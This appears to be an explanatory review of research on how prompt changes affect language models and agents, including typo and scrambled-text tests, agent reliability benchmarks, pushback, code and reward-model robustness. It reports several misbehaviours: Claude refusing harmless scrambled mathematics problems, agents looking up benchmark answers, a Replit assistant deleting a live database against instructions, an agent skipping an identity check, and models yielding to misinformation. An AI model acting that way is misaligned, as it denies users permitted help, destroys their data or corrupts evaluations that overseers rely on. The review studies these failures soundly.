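Typing errors still lower accuracy. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, altered one word in ten by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. As a control, they inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know". They used GSM8K and three benchmarks of reading and common sense, testing open models on 1,000 questions from each and OpenAI's models on 100 from each. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four benchmarks.

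| | Unaltered | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Fillers had almost no effect on the open models. Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on the original GSM8K problems, 84.0% with fillers and 56.9% with swapped letters. Prompt length is therefore not the main cause of the drop with swapped letters.

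But some of the altered problems no longer had the original answer. A program that swaps adjacent characters can turn 48 into 84, and a model that correctly solves the altered problem is then marked wrong. Among GSM8K problems that the four open models had first solved, Zhu and colleagues found that 77% of the correct answers became incorrect when a swap affected a number, compared with 33% when it affected only words. The 33% figure is the better guide to robustness, and it is still high for typos that most readers would barely notice.

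The researchers tried to trace how misspellings lower accuracy. A misspelled word breaks into unusual tokens, so the model receives different vectors for it. The misspelling also changes the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token influences the processing of the others. In an experiment on 100 problems, the researchers restored the original vectors, the original attention or both in a Llama model while it read the misspelled text. Restoring the vectors recovered 56% of the lost accuracy and restoring both recovered 71%, but restoring the attention alone made the results worse. They conclude that the vectors and the attention have to be corrected together.

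Their evidence that broken-up words cause the errors is mixed. They compared misspelled problems with problems padded to the same length. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2% with padding, 64.2% with neighbouring-key typos and 68.2% with swapped letters, the last only 1.2 points below its score on the unaltered problems. In the main test, the same nominal rate of swapped letters cut the model's GSM8K score from 69.8% to 42.0%, so the controlled experiment didn't reproduce the effect it was meant to explain.

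Zhu and colleagues also report that reasoning makes GPT-5.4 more fragile. With reasoning, neighbouring-key typos lowered accuracy by an extra 5.4 points, or about 22 of 400 questions. Reasoning increased the loss from 6 points to 23 in a test of choosing the right continuation of a text, but reduced it from 16 to 8 in one about everyday physical tasks. With only 100 questions per benchmark, the finding needs further testing before it can be relied on. It also contrasts with the Qwen-3 results, in which reasoning made answers to paraphrased mathematics problems more consistent.

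### Scrambled mathematics problems

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) avoided doubtful paraphrases by using changes that a program can reverse exactly. They applied 13 such changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Group | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Substitutions | "not not" before adjectives and numbers; words replaced by opposites; words put in wrappers, such as "2(number)" |
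| Two problems mixed together | alternating lines; alternating words; alternating characters |
| Reversals | order of sentences; order of words; letters within each word |
| Text laid out in a grid | zigzag across the rows; around the edge of a rectangle; back and forth along the rows; down and up the columns |

The researchers explained the rule in the prompt and instructed the model to recover the original problem before solving it. They left out the explanation only for "not not", because a reader can ignore those words. They ran each problem 8 times on the three commercial models and 16 times on the five open models.

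Average accuracy across the transformations fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, an open model from Nvidia. Accuracy fell by 52% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because it refused to answer.

Broken-up words alone are unlikely to explain why GPT-5.4 fails on misspelled school mathematics, because it lost little on competition problems in which the letters of every word were reversed. That reversal breaks up its tokens at least as badly as the two-letter swaps in the study of typing errors, which affected one word out of ten. The two tests gave GPT-5.4 different amounts of time to reason. Typing errors can also destroy information that the model could recover from reversed text. If a swap turns 48 into 84, nothing in the prompt shows the original number.

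If average accuracy is 97% across 13 versions of each problem, strict accuracy could be anywhere from 61% to 97%. The paper reports average accuracy for each transformation but doesn't combine the results for the different versions of each problem.

#### Does decoding make the task harder?

Golikov and colleagues describe the transformations as trivial for a person with pen and paper and say that they keep the difficulty constant. The mathematics does stay the same, but the model now has two tasks:

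$$P(\text{correct})=P(\text{decoded})\times P(\text{solved}\mid\text{decoded})$$

If a model can't solve a problem it has failed to decode, then a model that solves 80% of the plain problems and correctly decodes a quarter of the scrambled ones would score 20% on the scrambled ones, even if it were as good at mathematics as before.

The results suggest that decoding accounts for much of the loss. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran down and up the columns. Qwen3-30B scored 16% and about 1%, respectively. Both grids contain the same problems, but every other row of the first reads normally, while the second puts the letters of a word on different lines. All the models did fairly well on the substitutions, which keep the text in order and are the closest of the 13 changes to ordinary rewording.

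A low score on the grids is therefore poor evidence that a model's mathematical reasoning is fragile. Asking each model to write out the decoded problem, and scoring that text separately from the answer, would show how much of the loss comes from decoding the problem and how much from solving it.

The limit on reply length also matters. On the rectangle task, the limit was 32,000 tokens, and Golikov and colleagues counted unfinished replies as failures. Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and solved none of the problems. Some of these attempts might have succeeded with a higher limit, though the researchers describe them as unproductive loops.

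To remove decoding, they gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The earlier problems don't affect its correct answer, so this is also a label-preserving change. All the open models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem, while the commercial models were less affected. In the smaller open models, the researchers measured 10% to 16.5% of attention in the middle and late layers going to the earlier problems and their solutions. They propose that a model should be able to clear its working notes between steps. The measurement fits that idea but doesn't prove that attention to the earlier problems caused the errors.

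#### Does a refusal count as a failure?

Claude Opus 4.6 refused most of the prompts that involved rearranged characters. Golikov and colleagues hypothesize that its safety filters mistook these prompts for attempts to hide forbidden instructions. This is plausible because people do use encoded text that way, but the researchers had no access to the filters.

A refusal counts as a failure in worst-case accuracy, because the problem is harmless, the model answers it correctly when it is written in plain text, and a person who needs the solution doesn't get it.

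A refusal still differs from a wrong answer, even when both count as failures in a single score. The user can see a refusal and rephrase the request, but may not notice a wrong number. Better mathematical training would not help a model that never attempts the problem. A company might also deliberately have its model refuse scrambled text, despite the drawbacks. It therefore makes sense to count refusals as failures in strict accuracy, but also to publish their share and the accuracy on prompts that the model attempted. Claude's 52% and Nemotron-7B's 53% look like the same result, although Claude declined to attempt problems while Nemotron-7B attempted them and failed.

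### Whether rigid scoring creates the problem

Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score replies. For example, if a model answers "New York City" to one wording of a question and "NYC" to another, a program that looks for an exact match with "New York City" marks the second answer wrong. When they had a language model judge the replies instead, much of the variation between prompts disappeared.

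Kostić and colleagues scored the same SQuAD replies in three ways, which partly tests this objection. Across the 23 models, synonyms lowered the exact-match score by an average of 4.2 points, the word-overlap score by 3.4 and a score based on similarity of meaning by 1.8. The drop under the last method, the most lenient, was less than half the drop in exact match, as we would expect if the objection were right.

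However, the lenient similarity score also gives partial credit for wrong answers, which narrows the range of scores. GPT-4.1-mini started at 77.2% by exact match and 94.4% by similarity. Synonyms increased its shortfall from a perfect score by 20% under exact match (from 22.8 to 27.3 points) and by 34% under similarity (from 5.6 to 7.5), so by this measure lenient scoring doesn't make the effect smaller.

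The objection about rigid scoring is weaker for multiple-choice questions such as MMLU's, because the answer is a letter and has no synonyms. A scoring program can still miss the letter in a long reply, but it would have to do so far more often after words were replaced with synonyms to produce an average loss of 7.7 points. Unsound rewrites of the questions are a more likely source of error here than rigid scoring.

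It also fails to explain the results on SimpleQA and TruthfulQA. For the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues already used the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues recommend, and in mathematics they accepted different forms of the same number, but flips remained common in both. Both groups could be right about what they tested, because Hua and colleagues varied the template around the questions, while Faghih and colleagues varied the questions themselves.

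The mathematics tests by Zhu and colleagues and Golikov and colleagues are more likely to have marked correct answers wrong. Both extracted the final answer by looking for a prescribed marker, so a model that solved the problem but left out the marker could have lost the point. GPT-5.4 scored 97% on unaltered GSM8K problems with reasoning off, so it could clearly follow the format, but neither study reports how often altered prompts led to correct answers in the wrong format.

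For some uses, the format is part of the task, so a judge that is lenient about format would hide a real failure, such as the invalid JSON that Qwen2.5 returned in Maiti and Chowdhury's test.

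## What tests of conversations, agents, code and automatic judges have found

In a test of an agent that changes airline bookings, the label is the booking that should exist when the agent has finished. The label is this outcome rather than a sequence of steps because two good runs may question the customer, look up flights and edit records in different orders. A label-preserving change can alter the customer's wording, the format of a date or the order of the fields in a record, as long as the same booking is still correct. τ-bench checks the outcome by comparing the final state of a database with a target. GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, checks a short final answer.

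An agent can reach the correct final state and still act wrongly along the way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that makes the right change but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. Pan and colleagues argue that the definition of failure should include such processes, along with unauthorised actions and privacy breaches. They would also count a run as a success when the system finds that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. A tester who accepts this has to specify the rules of conduct as well as the outcome, and pass only the runs that satisfy both.

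### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest dates from March 2024, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 GAIA tasks and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the 24 in which Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 2025.

The protocol runs each task five times with identical input, then with five paraphrases of its instructions. Other runs change the format of the data and tools or make some tool calls fail. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so differences between identical runs come mostly from the rounding and batching effects described earlier. Reasoning models kept their default settings.

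Removing the 24 faulty airline tasks raised every agent's accuracy but didn't reliably improve consistency. That makes sense, because an agent that handles a task correctly every time is consistently marked as failing when the answer key is wrong.

In the GAIA tests, agents could open a file that contained the correct answers, and in many runs they went straight to online copies of the benchmark, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of the results. The researchers blocked access to both for the final version of the paper. Such leaks inflate robustness scores as well as accuracy, because an agent that looks up the answer will find the same one however the tester words the question.

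### The consistency score

To measure outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues compute the share of runs p in which the agent completes a task. The variance of these results is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. The score for the task is

$$1-\frac{p(1-p)}{0.25}=(2p-1)^2$$

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 for five successes, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. The scale is symmetrical, so one success out of five also scores 0.36, and an agent that always fails scores 1. The formula equals 1 minus twice the pairwise disagreement.

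An earlier version of the paper used a different estimate of the variance, which turned every mixed record into a score of 0. The old score was therefore simply the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. The correction gives partial credit, but it also flatters agents when there are few runs. If the true success rate is p and the tester makes K runs, the expected score is

$$(2p-1)^2+\frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

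An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but on average it gets 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three.

Princeton University's *Benchmark: GAIA* lists outcome consistency scores between 0.58 and 0.84. GPT-5.5 completed 62.8% of the tasks on average and had a consistency score of 0.60. Each task can lower the score by at most one task's share, so GPT-5.5 must have had mixed results on at least about 40% of the tasks. Four agents tied for the highest score, 0.84. Three of them had accuracies between 68.5% and 79.2%, while the fourth completed only 12.9% of the tasks and scored high because it failed consistently.

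### Consistent success and consistent failure

The table combines τ-bench figures from Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. Its three rows of task counts are calculated from the published accuracy and consistency, and sometimes more than one combination of counts fits. The figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, although the paper describes five. For example, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% is 62 successes out of 78 runs. Five runs of each task would make 130, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives that percentage.

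| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.5% | 60.3% | 20.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.761 |
| Tasks completed in all three runs | 18–19 | 12–13 | 1–3 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Tasks failed in all three runs | 2–3 | 7–8 | 16–18 |

GPT-5.5, from April 2026, completed at least 18 tasks every time, and Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, at most three. Yet Haiku looks almost as consistent as GPT-5.5. The difference of 0.07 in their consistency comes from two tasks.

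This affects how to read the paper's main conclusion, that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. The conclusion follows from the score Rabanser and colleagues used, which they deliberately designed to exclude capability. But someone choosing an agent is more likely to want to know how many tasks it will complete every time. The newer model is far better on that measure, which is strict accuracy applied to repeated runs.

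The GAIA results support the paper's conclusion more strongly because they cover more tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable overall. Even a capable agent like GPT-5.5 gave mixed results on a large share of the tasks.

Smaller models often scored as high on consistency as larger ones, or higher. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs vary more. Smaller models could also score high by failing the same tasks on every run. Rabanser and colleagues give this explanation for agents that became more consistent as GAIA tasks got harder.

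The study also compares the steps taken in different runs. One score measures whether an agent uses the same mix of actions each time, and another uses Levenshtein distance to measure whether it performs them in the same order. On GAIA, the score for the mix ranges from 0.71 to 0.90 and the score for order from 0.53 to 0.79. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents reliably select similar actions but vary their order. But under these formulas the score for order can never exceed the score for the mix, so only the size of the gap is informative. A different order isn't a failure if the outcome is right and the agent has broken no rules, but it makes the agent's work harder to audit.

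An unstable agent would be easier to use if its stated confidence distinguished its successes from its failures. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They calculated how often a successful run had a higher rating than a failed one; chance would give 0.5. On GAIA, the scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.80, and the most accurate agent scored lowest. In recent models, the average rating has moved closer to the actual success rate, which helps predict how many tasks will fail but not which ones.

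### Paraphrased instructions

GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which imitate hurried typing with abbreviations, small errors, fragments and remarks such as "I think". In τ-bench, where a language model plays the customer, the researchers also told that model to keep this style in its later messages.

Some of these paraphrases may have changed the task's difficulty. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase printed in the paper names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. The filter the paper describes removed stray formatting and texts shorter than ten characters, but these steps don't check whether the meaning stayed the same.

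The prompt robustness score compares average accuracy on the paraphrases with average accuracy on the original instructions:

$$R_{\text{prompt}}=\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on paraphrases}}{\text{original accuracy}},\,1\right)$$

Without the cap at 1, this score would equal 1 minus the performance drop rate. It uses only averages, so gains and losses can cancel out. The earlier example, in which 175 of 1,000 answers flipped, would score 0.99. The cap also hides any net improvement, so bad luck in the paraphrased runs can lower the score but good luck can't raise it above 1.

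On GAIA, the scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with 12.9% accuracy scored lowest, although it lost only about four percentage points. An agent with 68.5% accuracy scored higher, at 0.77, despite losing about 16 points. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91 and lost nearly six points.

On the τ-bench tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku both scored 1.00 for robustness, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.87. Haiku's perfect score means little because it completed few tasks to begin with. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing does less harm on τ-bench than on GAIA because τ-bench tasks have only a few valid sequences of actions. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a different web search, and the error can grow with each step.

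### Failed tools and changed formats

In the fault test, each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a simulated problem. Timeouts made up 30% of these problems, server errors 25%, rate limits 20% and network failures 15%. In the other 10%, the tool returned incomplete, malformed or empty data.

Technical failures barely reduced most agents' accuracy. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their original accuracy, and the other kept 62%. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but remain vulnerable to changes in wording.

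However, the fault test may have been mild. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so only about 2.1% of all calls return a lasting error to the agent. In a task with ten calls, the agent would have about an 81% chance of encountering no lasting errors. Paraphrasing changes the instructions in every run, so the two tests disturb the agent to very different degrees.

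The format test renamed fields, for example from `flight_number` to `flightNumber`, changed "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM" and wrapped each reply in an extra layer of structure. On τ-bench, these changes lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy more than paraphrasing did. It kept 92% of its original accuracy, with 57 successful runs instead of 62. Agents generally did well on this test too, but the researchers acknowledge that it covers only some of the changes that happen in real use, where companies also move databases and replace whole interfaces.

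The paper also argues that its metrics could have exposed several public failures before release. In one, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database against instructions. The paper suggests that a paraphrase test would have shown whether the assistant obeyed those instructions when they were reworded. This is plausible, but the paper only matches incidents to metrics and reports no tests of the systems involved.

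### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy is consistent by definition, but point out that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve. Until agents reach 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, an engineer can identify them and either fix them or send them to a person, but if it fails on different tasks in each run, the engineer has no fixed set to work on.

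The consistency formula limits how large such differences can be. An agent with average accuracy a has a consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Highly accurate agents must therefore be consistent, but an agent with 80% accuracy can have a consistency anywhere from 0.36 to 1.

The researchers concede more about robustness than they need to, because perfect accuracy on the original instructions doesn't guarantee accuracy on other wordings. An agent could complete every benchmark task as written and still fail whenever a customer abbreviates a date. A separate robustness test would be redundant only if the agent had perfect accuracy over the whole perturbation set, and accuracy over that set is what the robustness test is meant to measure.

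A second objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming assistant should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several routes may cope better with an unexpected obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and let users leave out or reweight any score. The objection is weaker against comparing outcomes than against comparing the steps an agent takes, because a customer entitled to a refund should get it every time.

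### Pushback in conversation

In a conversation, the user can push back on a correct answer. If a model says that Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911 and the user replies "No, it was 1903", the correct year is still 1911, however many times the user objects. Repeated pushback is therefore a label-preserving change as long as it contains no new evidence.

The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) describes a *Scientific Reports* study of seven models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama-3-70B, and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers examined whether, in long conversations, a model reaffirmed false statements that kept recurring, changed its position under increasingly argumentative prompts, and corrected its errors when given a second chance.

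GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least likely. All seven models were easier to mislead on obscure topics. The researchers take this as a sign that more training data on a topic makes a model harder to mislead. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which the researchers call "reverberation". Marvin Slepian, the senior researcher and a cardiologist, warns that anyone relying on such a model for a critical decision would get advice that depended on when the conversation stopped.

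DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable model, but mostly because it gave sarcastic replies that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably, so its ranking may reflect the scoring more than whether it gave up correct positions. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) corrected all their errors when given a second chance. If the items were true-or-false statements, a model that reversed its answer whenever anyone questioned it would also score 100%. The second-chance result is therefore informative only alongside a test that questions correct first answers, just as testers need both label-preserving and label-changing edits.

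Reverberation also affects scoring, because grading only the last reply would pass a model that wavered but happened to end on the right answer. Strict accuracy over the conversation requires a correct answer after every objection, so it falls as the conversation gets longer, just as it does when a tester adds versions of a question. Objections aren't separate versions, though, because the model's earlier replies remain in the conversation and influence later ones. A control conversation that repeats the question neutrally would show how many changes happen without pressure.

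All seven models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the ranking doesn't describe current products. Slepian says the same faults remained throughout the three-year study.

### Code

For a programming task, any program that behaves as required is a correct answer. Many different programs can sort a list, for example, so testers check the model's program by running it on unit tests, which are sample inputs with known correct outputs.

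*ReCode*, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues published in 2022, brought worst-case scoring to code generation. The researchers made more than 30 kinds of change to short programming problems, altering the written description, the names of functions and variables, the syntax of code already in the prompt, or its layout. If a change renames a function from `sort_list` to `sortList`, the unit tests must use the new name too, or they will reject a correct program.

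The main measure is called robust pass. With one attempt at each of s altered versions, it is the share of problems for which the model's program passes the unit tests every time:

$$\text{RP}_s@1=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j\le s}\,\text{pass}(x_i^{(j)})$$

This is strict accuracy over the s versions. When the tester makes n attempts at each version, ReCode counts an attempt as robust only if it passes for every version. If r attempts are robust, the chance that a random choice of k attempts includes at least one of them is

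$$1-\binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The score therefore requires every version to pass, but only one attempt to succeed. Pass^k, by contrast, requires every attempt to succeed.

Models at the time were most sensitive to changes in syntax. People judged that more than 90% of the altered prompts kept their meaning. Even so, if 10% did not, and these faults were independent, 41% of sets of five would contain at least one faulty prompt.

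In *CodeCrash* (2025), Lam and colleagues restructured programs or added misleading comments to them, then asked 17 language models to predict the output. Comments have no effect when a program runs, so adding them can't change the correct answer. The models' performance still fell by an average of 23.2%, or 13.8% when they reasoned step by step.

Both studies use short, self-contained code. A coding agent works on a whole project and chooses which files to read and which tests to run, so a change of wording could also lead it to read the wrong file. Rabanser and colleagues plan to extend their tests to two such agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

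### Automatic judges and reward models

Many of these tests depend on a language model to grade the results. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o read the agents' transcripts, look for broken rules and rate how serious each error was. The scores also depended on how the researchers converted these ratings. GPT-4o's instructions define a rating between 3.5 and 5.5 out of 10 as medium, but the scoring formula counts it as low, with half the weight of a medium error. The researchers list their reliance on an automatic judge as a limitation.

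A reward model is a judge that gives a reply a numerical score. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, so a chatbot can learn the reward model's errors. The standard test checks whether the reward model scores the better of two replies to a request higher. The label is the ranking of the two replies, so the exact scores don't matter. Suppose the better reply scores 2.1 and the worse one 1.9. If rewording the better reply lowers its score to 1.8, the ranking flips, even though it is still the better reply.

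*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the items of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, in ways meant to preserve either the meaning or the ranking of the responses. These included paraphrases, translation to another language and back, typing errors, irrelevant additions such as web addresses, and changes specific to code and mathematics. The leading reward models lost substantial accuracy even after minor changes, and some fell well below the 50% expected from guessing.

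If a change only made the replies harder to read, the reward model's accuracy should fall toward 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy below 50% means that the model systematically scores the worse reply higher. This suggests that it had relied on some feature of the text that usually accompanied the better replies, and that the change removed or reversed that feature.

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases. For a reply y to a request x, with a paraphrase ỹ and a reward r, they added a penalty to the usual training loss:

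$$\text{loss}=\text{ranking loss}+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The number α sets the weight of the penalty. A reward model that gave every reply the same score would have a penalty of zero, so the ranking loss is needed to teach it to score good replies higher than bad ones.

Training on paraphrases also made the reward models more robust to other kinds of change. On RewardBench's set of difficult chat requests, it roughly halved the accuracy they lost when inputs changed. The researchers then used reward models to choose a chatbot's replies or to train the chatbot. Replies produced with the more robust model won up to 59% of comparisons with those produced with an ordinary one, where 50% would mean no difference.

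## What makes answers more consistent

Training a language model only for agreement between wordings can reward a constant answer, as the paraphrase penalty of Wu and colleagues would have done for reward models on its own. A common measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answer probabilities P and Q that the model computes for two wordings of a question:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

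This is zero whenever the two sets of probabilities match. A model that always answers 1903 to the Curie question, with the same confidence in every wording, therefore reaches the minimum, as does a model that answers "yes" to everything.

A remedy can also help on some questions and hurt on others. Suppose a model is trained to give every wording of a question the answer it used to give most of them. It would then get all five wordings of a question right if it used to get three right, but all five wrong if it used to give the same wrong answer to three. Its answers to each question would always agree, so its strict and average accuracy would both equal its old majority-vote accuracy. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, Faghih and colleagues measured 58.5% strict, 73.7% average and 75.1% majority-vote accuracy. This training would therefore raise strict accuracy by 16.6 points but average accuracy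 by only 1.4.

### Learning from the majority answer

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, used a majority vote to train models without an answer key. Their 11 datasets cover classification tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and have between 4 and 15 prompt templates each. For each training example, the method works as follows:

1. The model answers under every template. If more than half of the templates lead to the same label, that label becomes the target. Otherwise the method skips the example.
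2. Training raises the probability of the target under all the templates.
3. The method picks out the templates that favoured the target by the widest margins. It pulls the probabilities under the other templates towards the average of this confident group.
4. It also pulls the members of the confident group towards one another.

The loss for one example is

$$-\frac{\lambda}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log P(c^*\mid x_v)+\frac{w}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{KL}(q_s\,\|\,\bar q_T)+\beta\,\mathrm{JSD}(T)$$

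Here V is the number of templates, x_v is the example in template v, and c\* is the target. T is the confident group, and S contains the other templates. q_s is the model's probabilities under template s, and q̄_T is the average of its probabilities over T. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, measures how far the probabilities in T are from their average, and λ, w and β set the weights of the three terms.

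An earlier method, swarm distillation, pulls the predictions from all templates towards their average, including those from templates that lead to wrong answers. If the right answer gets probabilities of 90%, 80% and 10% under three templates, the average is 60%. Averaging only the two confident templates gives 85%, which is a better target.

The table shows average changes for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. F1 here is a classification score that falls when the model misses cases of a label or assigns the label wrongly.

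| Change in percentage points | Agreement between templates | Average F1 | Standard deviation of F1 across templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.4 | +1.4 | −0.5 |
| Majority label only (step 2) | +11.7 | +8.4 | −3.1 |
| Full method | +11.6 | +8.9 | −3.3 |

Almost all of the gain comes from the majority label. The extra terms add about half a point to F1 and nothing to agreement. A Llama model of the same size improved by similar amounts.

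The method failed where the majority was often wrong. In one dataset, WiC, models judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Qwen's agreement on WiC rose from 85% to 87%, while its F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. Such a low F1 and high agreement on a yes-or-no task suggest that Qwen was already giving nearly every item the same answer. Llama's agreement on WiC rose by almost six points, and its F1 fell by a similar amount.

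Hejabi and colleagues didn't report strict accuracy, but their figures sometimes give an upper limit for it. On RTE, a two-label dataset with ten templates, the chance that two templates led Qwen to the same label rose from 85.1% to 93.4%. At 93.4%, Qwen must have given the same label with all ten templates on between 67% and 88% of the items, so its strict accuracy was at most 88%.

The gains carried over to templates left out of training and to other datasets. Of 80 pairings of a training dataset with a different test dataset, F1 rose in 74 and agreement rose in 64. The researchers had excluded the three datasets with the weakest results as sources of training data, which probably raised these counts. They did not test typing errors or deliberately damaging edits.

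Training requires running the model with every template, but answering takes no more compute than before. The researchers limited the compute needed for training by training only adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged.

### Training on paraphrased questions

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) built a set of multiple-choice questions whose wording affects at least one model's answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased every question. Llama-3.1-8B then answered the original and both paraphrases with the options in eight different orders, giving 24 answers per question. Choi kept a question only if Llama was right in all eight orders for one or two of the three wordings, but not for all three. This left about 10,300 questions, 70% of them for training.

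Each training example contains a question and a paraphrase. The instructions tell the model to restate the question, write a paraphrase of its own and check that it would choose the same option for that paraphrase. Training then uses the ordinary supervised loss, where x is the prompt and y the target reply:

$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

This has no separate term for agreement, so a constant answer earns no special reward.

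To measure the result, Choi introduced *XParaCon*. Let aᵢⱼ be the model's accuracy on wording j of question i. The score is

$$-\log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{SD}(a_{i1},a_{i2},a_{i3})\right)$$

where SD is the standard deviation. An average deviation of 0.25 gives a score of 2 and one of 0.125 gives 3, so each additional point halves the deviation. A model that is always wrong has no deviation and an infinite score. XParaCon therefore measures how evenly a model performs, and says nothing about how well.

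| Before → after training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, accuracy | 78.1% → 79.8% | 69.7% → 73.5% | 80.2% → 82.1% |
| General knowledge, XParaCon | 2.19 → 2.63 | 2.66 → 2.85 | 2.85 → 2.92 |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 73.8% → 68.5% | 34.4% → 40.5% | 94.2% → 95.1% |
| Mathematics, XParaCon | 1.92 → 2.32 | 2.73 → 2.62 | 4.49 → 4.86 |

Before training, Mistral had a much better XParaCon than Llama in mathematics but less than half the accuracy. Training improved Llama's XParaCon but lowered its accuracy by 5.3 points, while Mistral's accuracy rose and its XParaCon worsened.

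Llama's gains in consistency are probably overstated. Choi chose the questions because Llama answered them inconsistently, so almost any change to the model would tend to make it look more consistent on them. The average deviation on general knowledge fell by 26% for Llama, but by only 12% for Mistral and 5% for Qwen, which were not used to select the questions.

The test paraphrases came from the same two models as the training paraphrases, so the results don't show whether the gains extend to typing errors or to other styles of rewording. The method also needs labelled questions, and replies are longer when the model restates and paraphrases each question before answering.

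### Long answers

When a prompt changes, a model's summary of a medical article can keep nearly all its wording but get one dose wrong. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that training for similarity between whole outputs can hide such errors. Their method, S²R², divides the output into segments and gives extra weight to those that change most.

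During training, the model processes the same reference summary twice, once after the original article and once after an altered version. The software averages the model's internal vectors within each segment, matches the two sets of segments and computes a drift d_u for each, based on 1 minus the cosine between matched vectors. With U segments, the loss is

$$\bar d+\frac{\log\left(e^{\beta d_1}+\dots+e^{\beta d_U}\right)}{\beta}$$

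The first term, d̄, is the average drift, and the second is close to the largest drift when β is high. If β is 10 and each of a summary's four segments drifts by 0.14, the loss is 0.42. If three drift by 0.02 and one by 0.50, the average is still 0.14 but the loss is 0.64. The method adds this loss to the usual loss for writing the reference summary, along with a penalty on large adapter weights.

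In the experiments, each segment was the text between two punctuation marks. The method therefore protects whichever segments drift most, whether or not they carry the main content. Li and colleagues did not give extra weight to names, numbers and conclusions, which they leave to future work.

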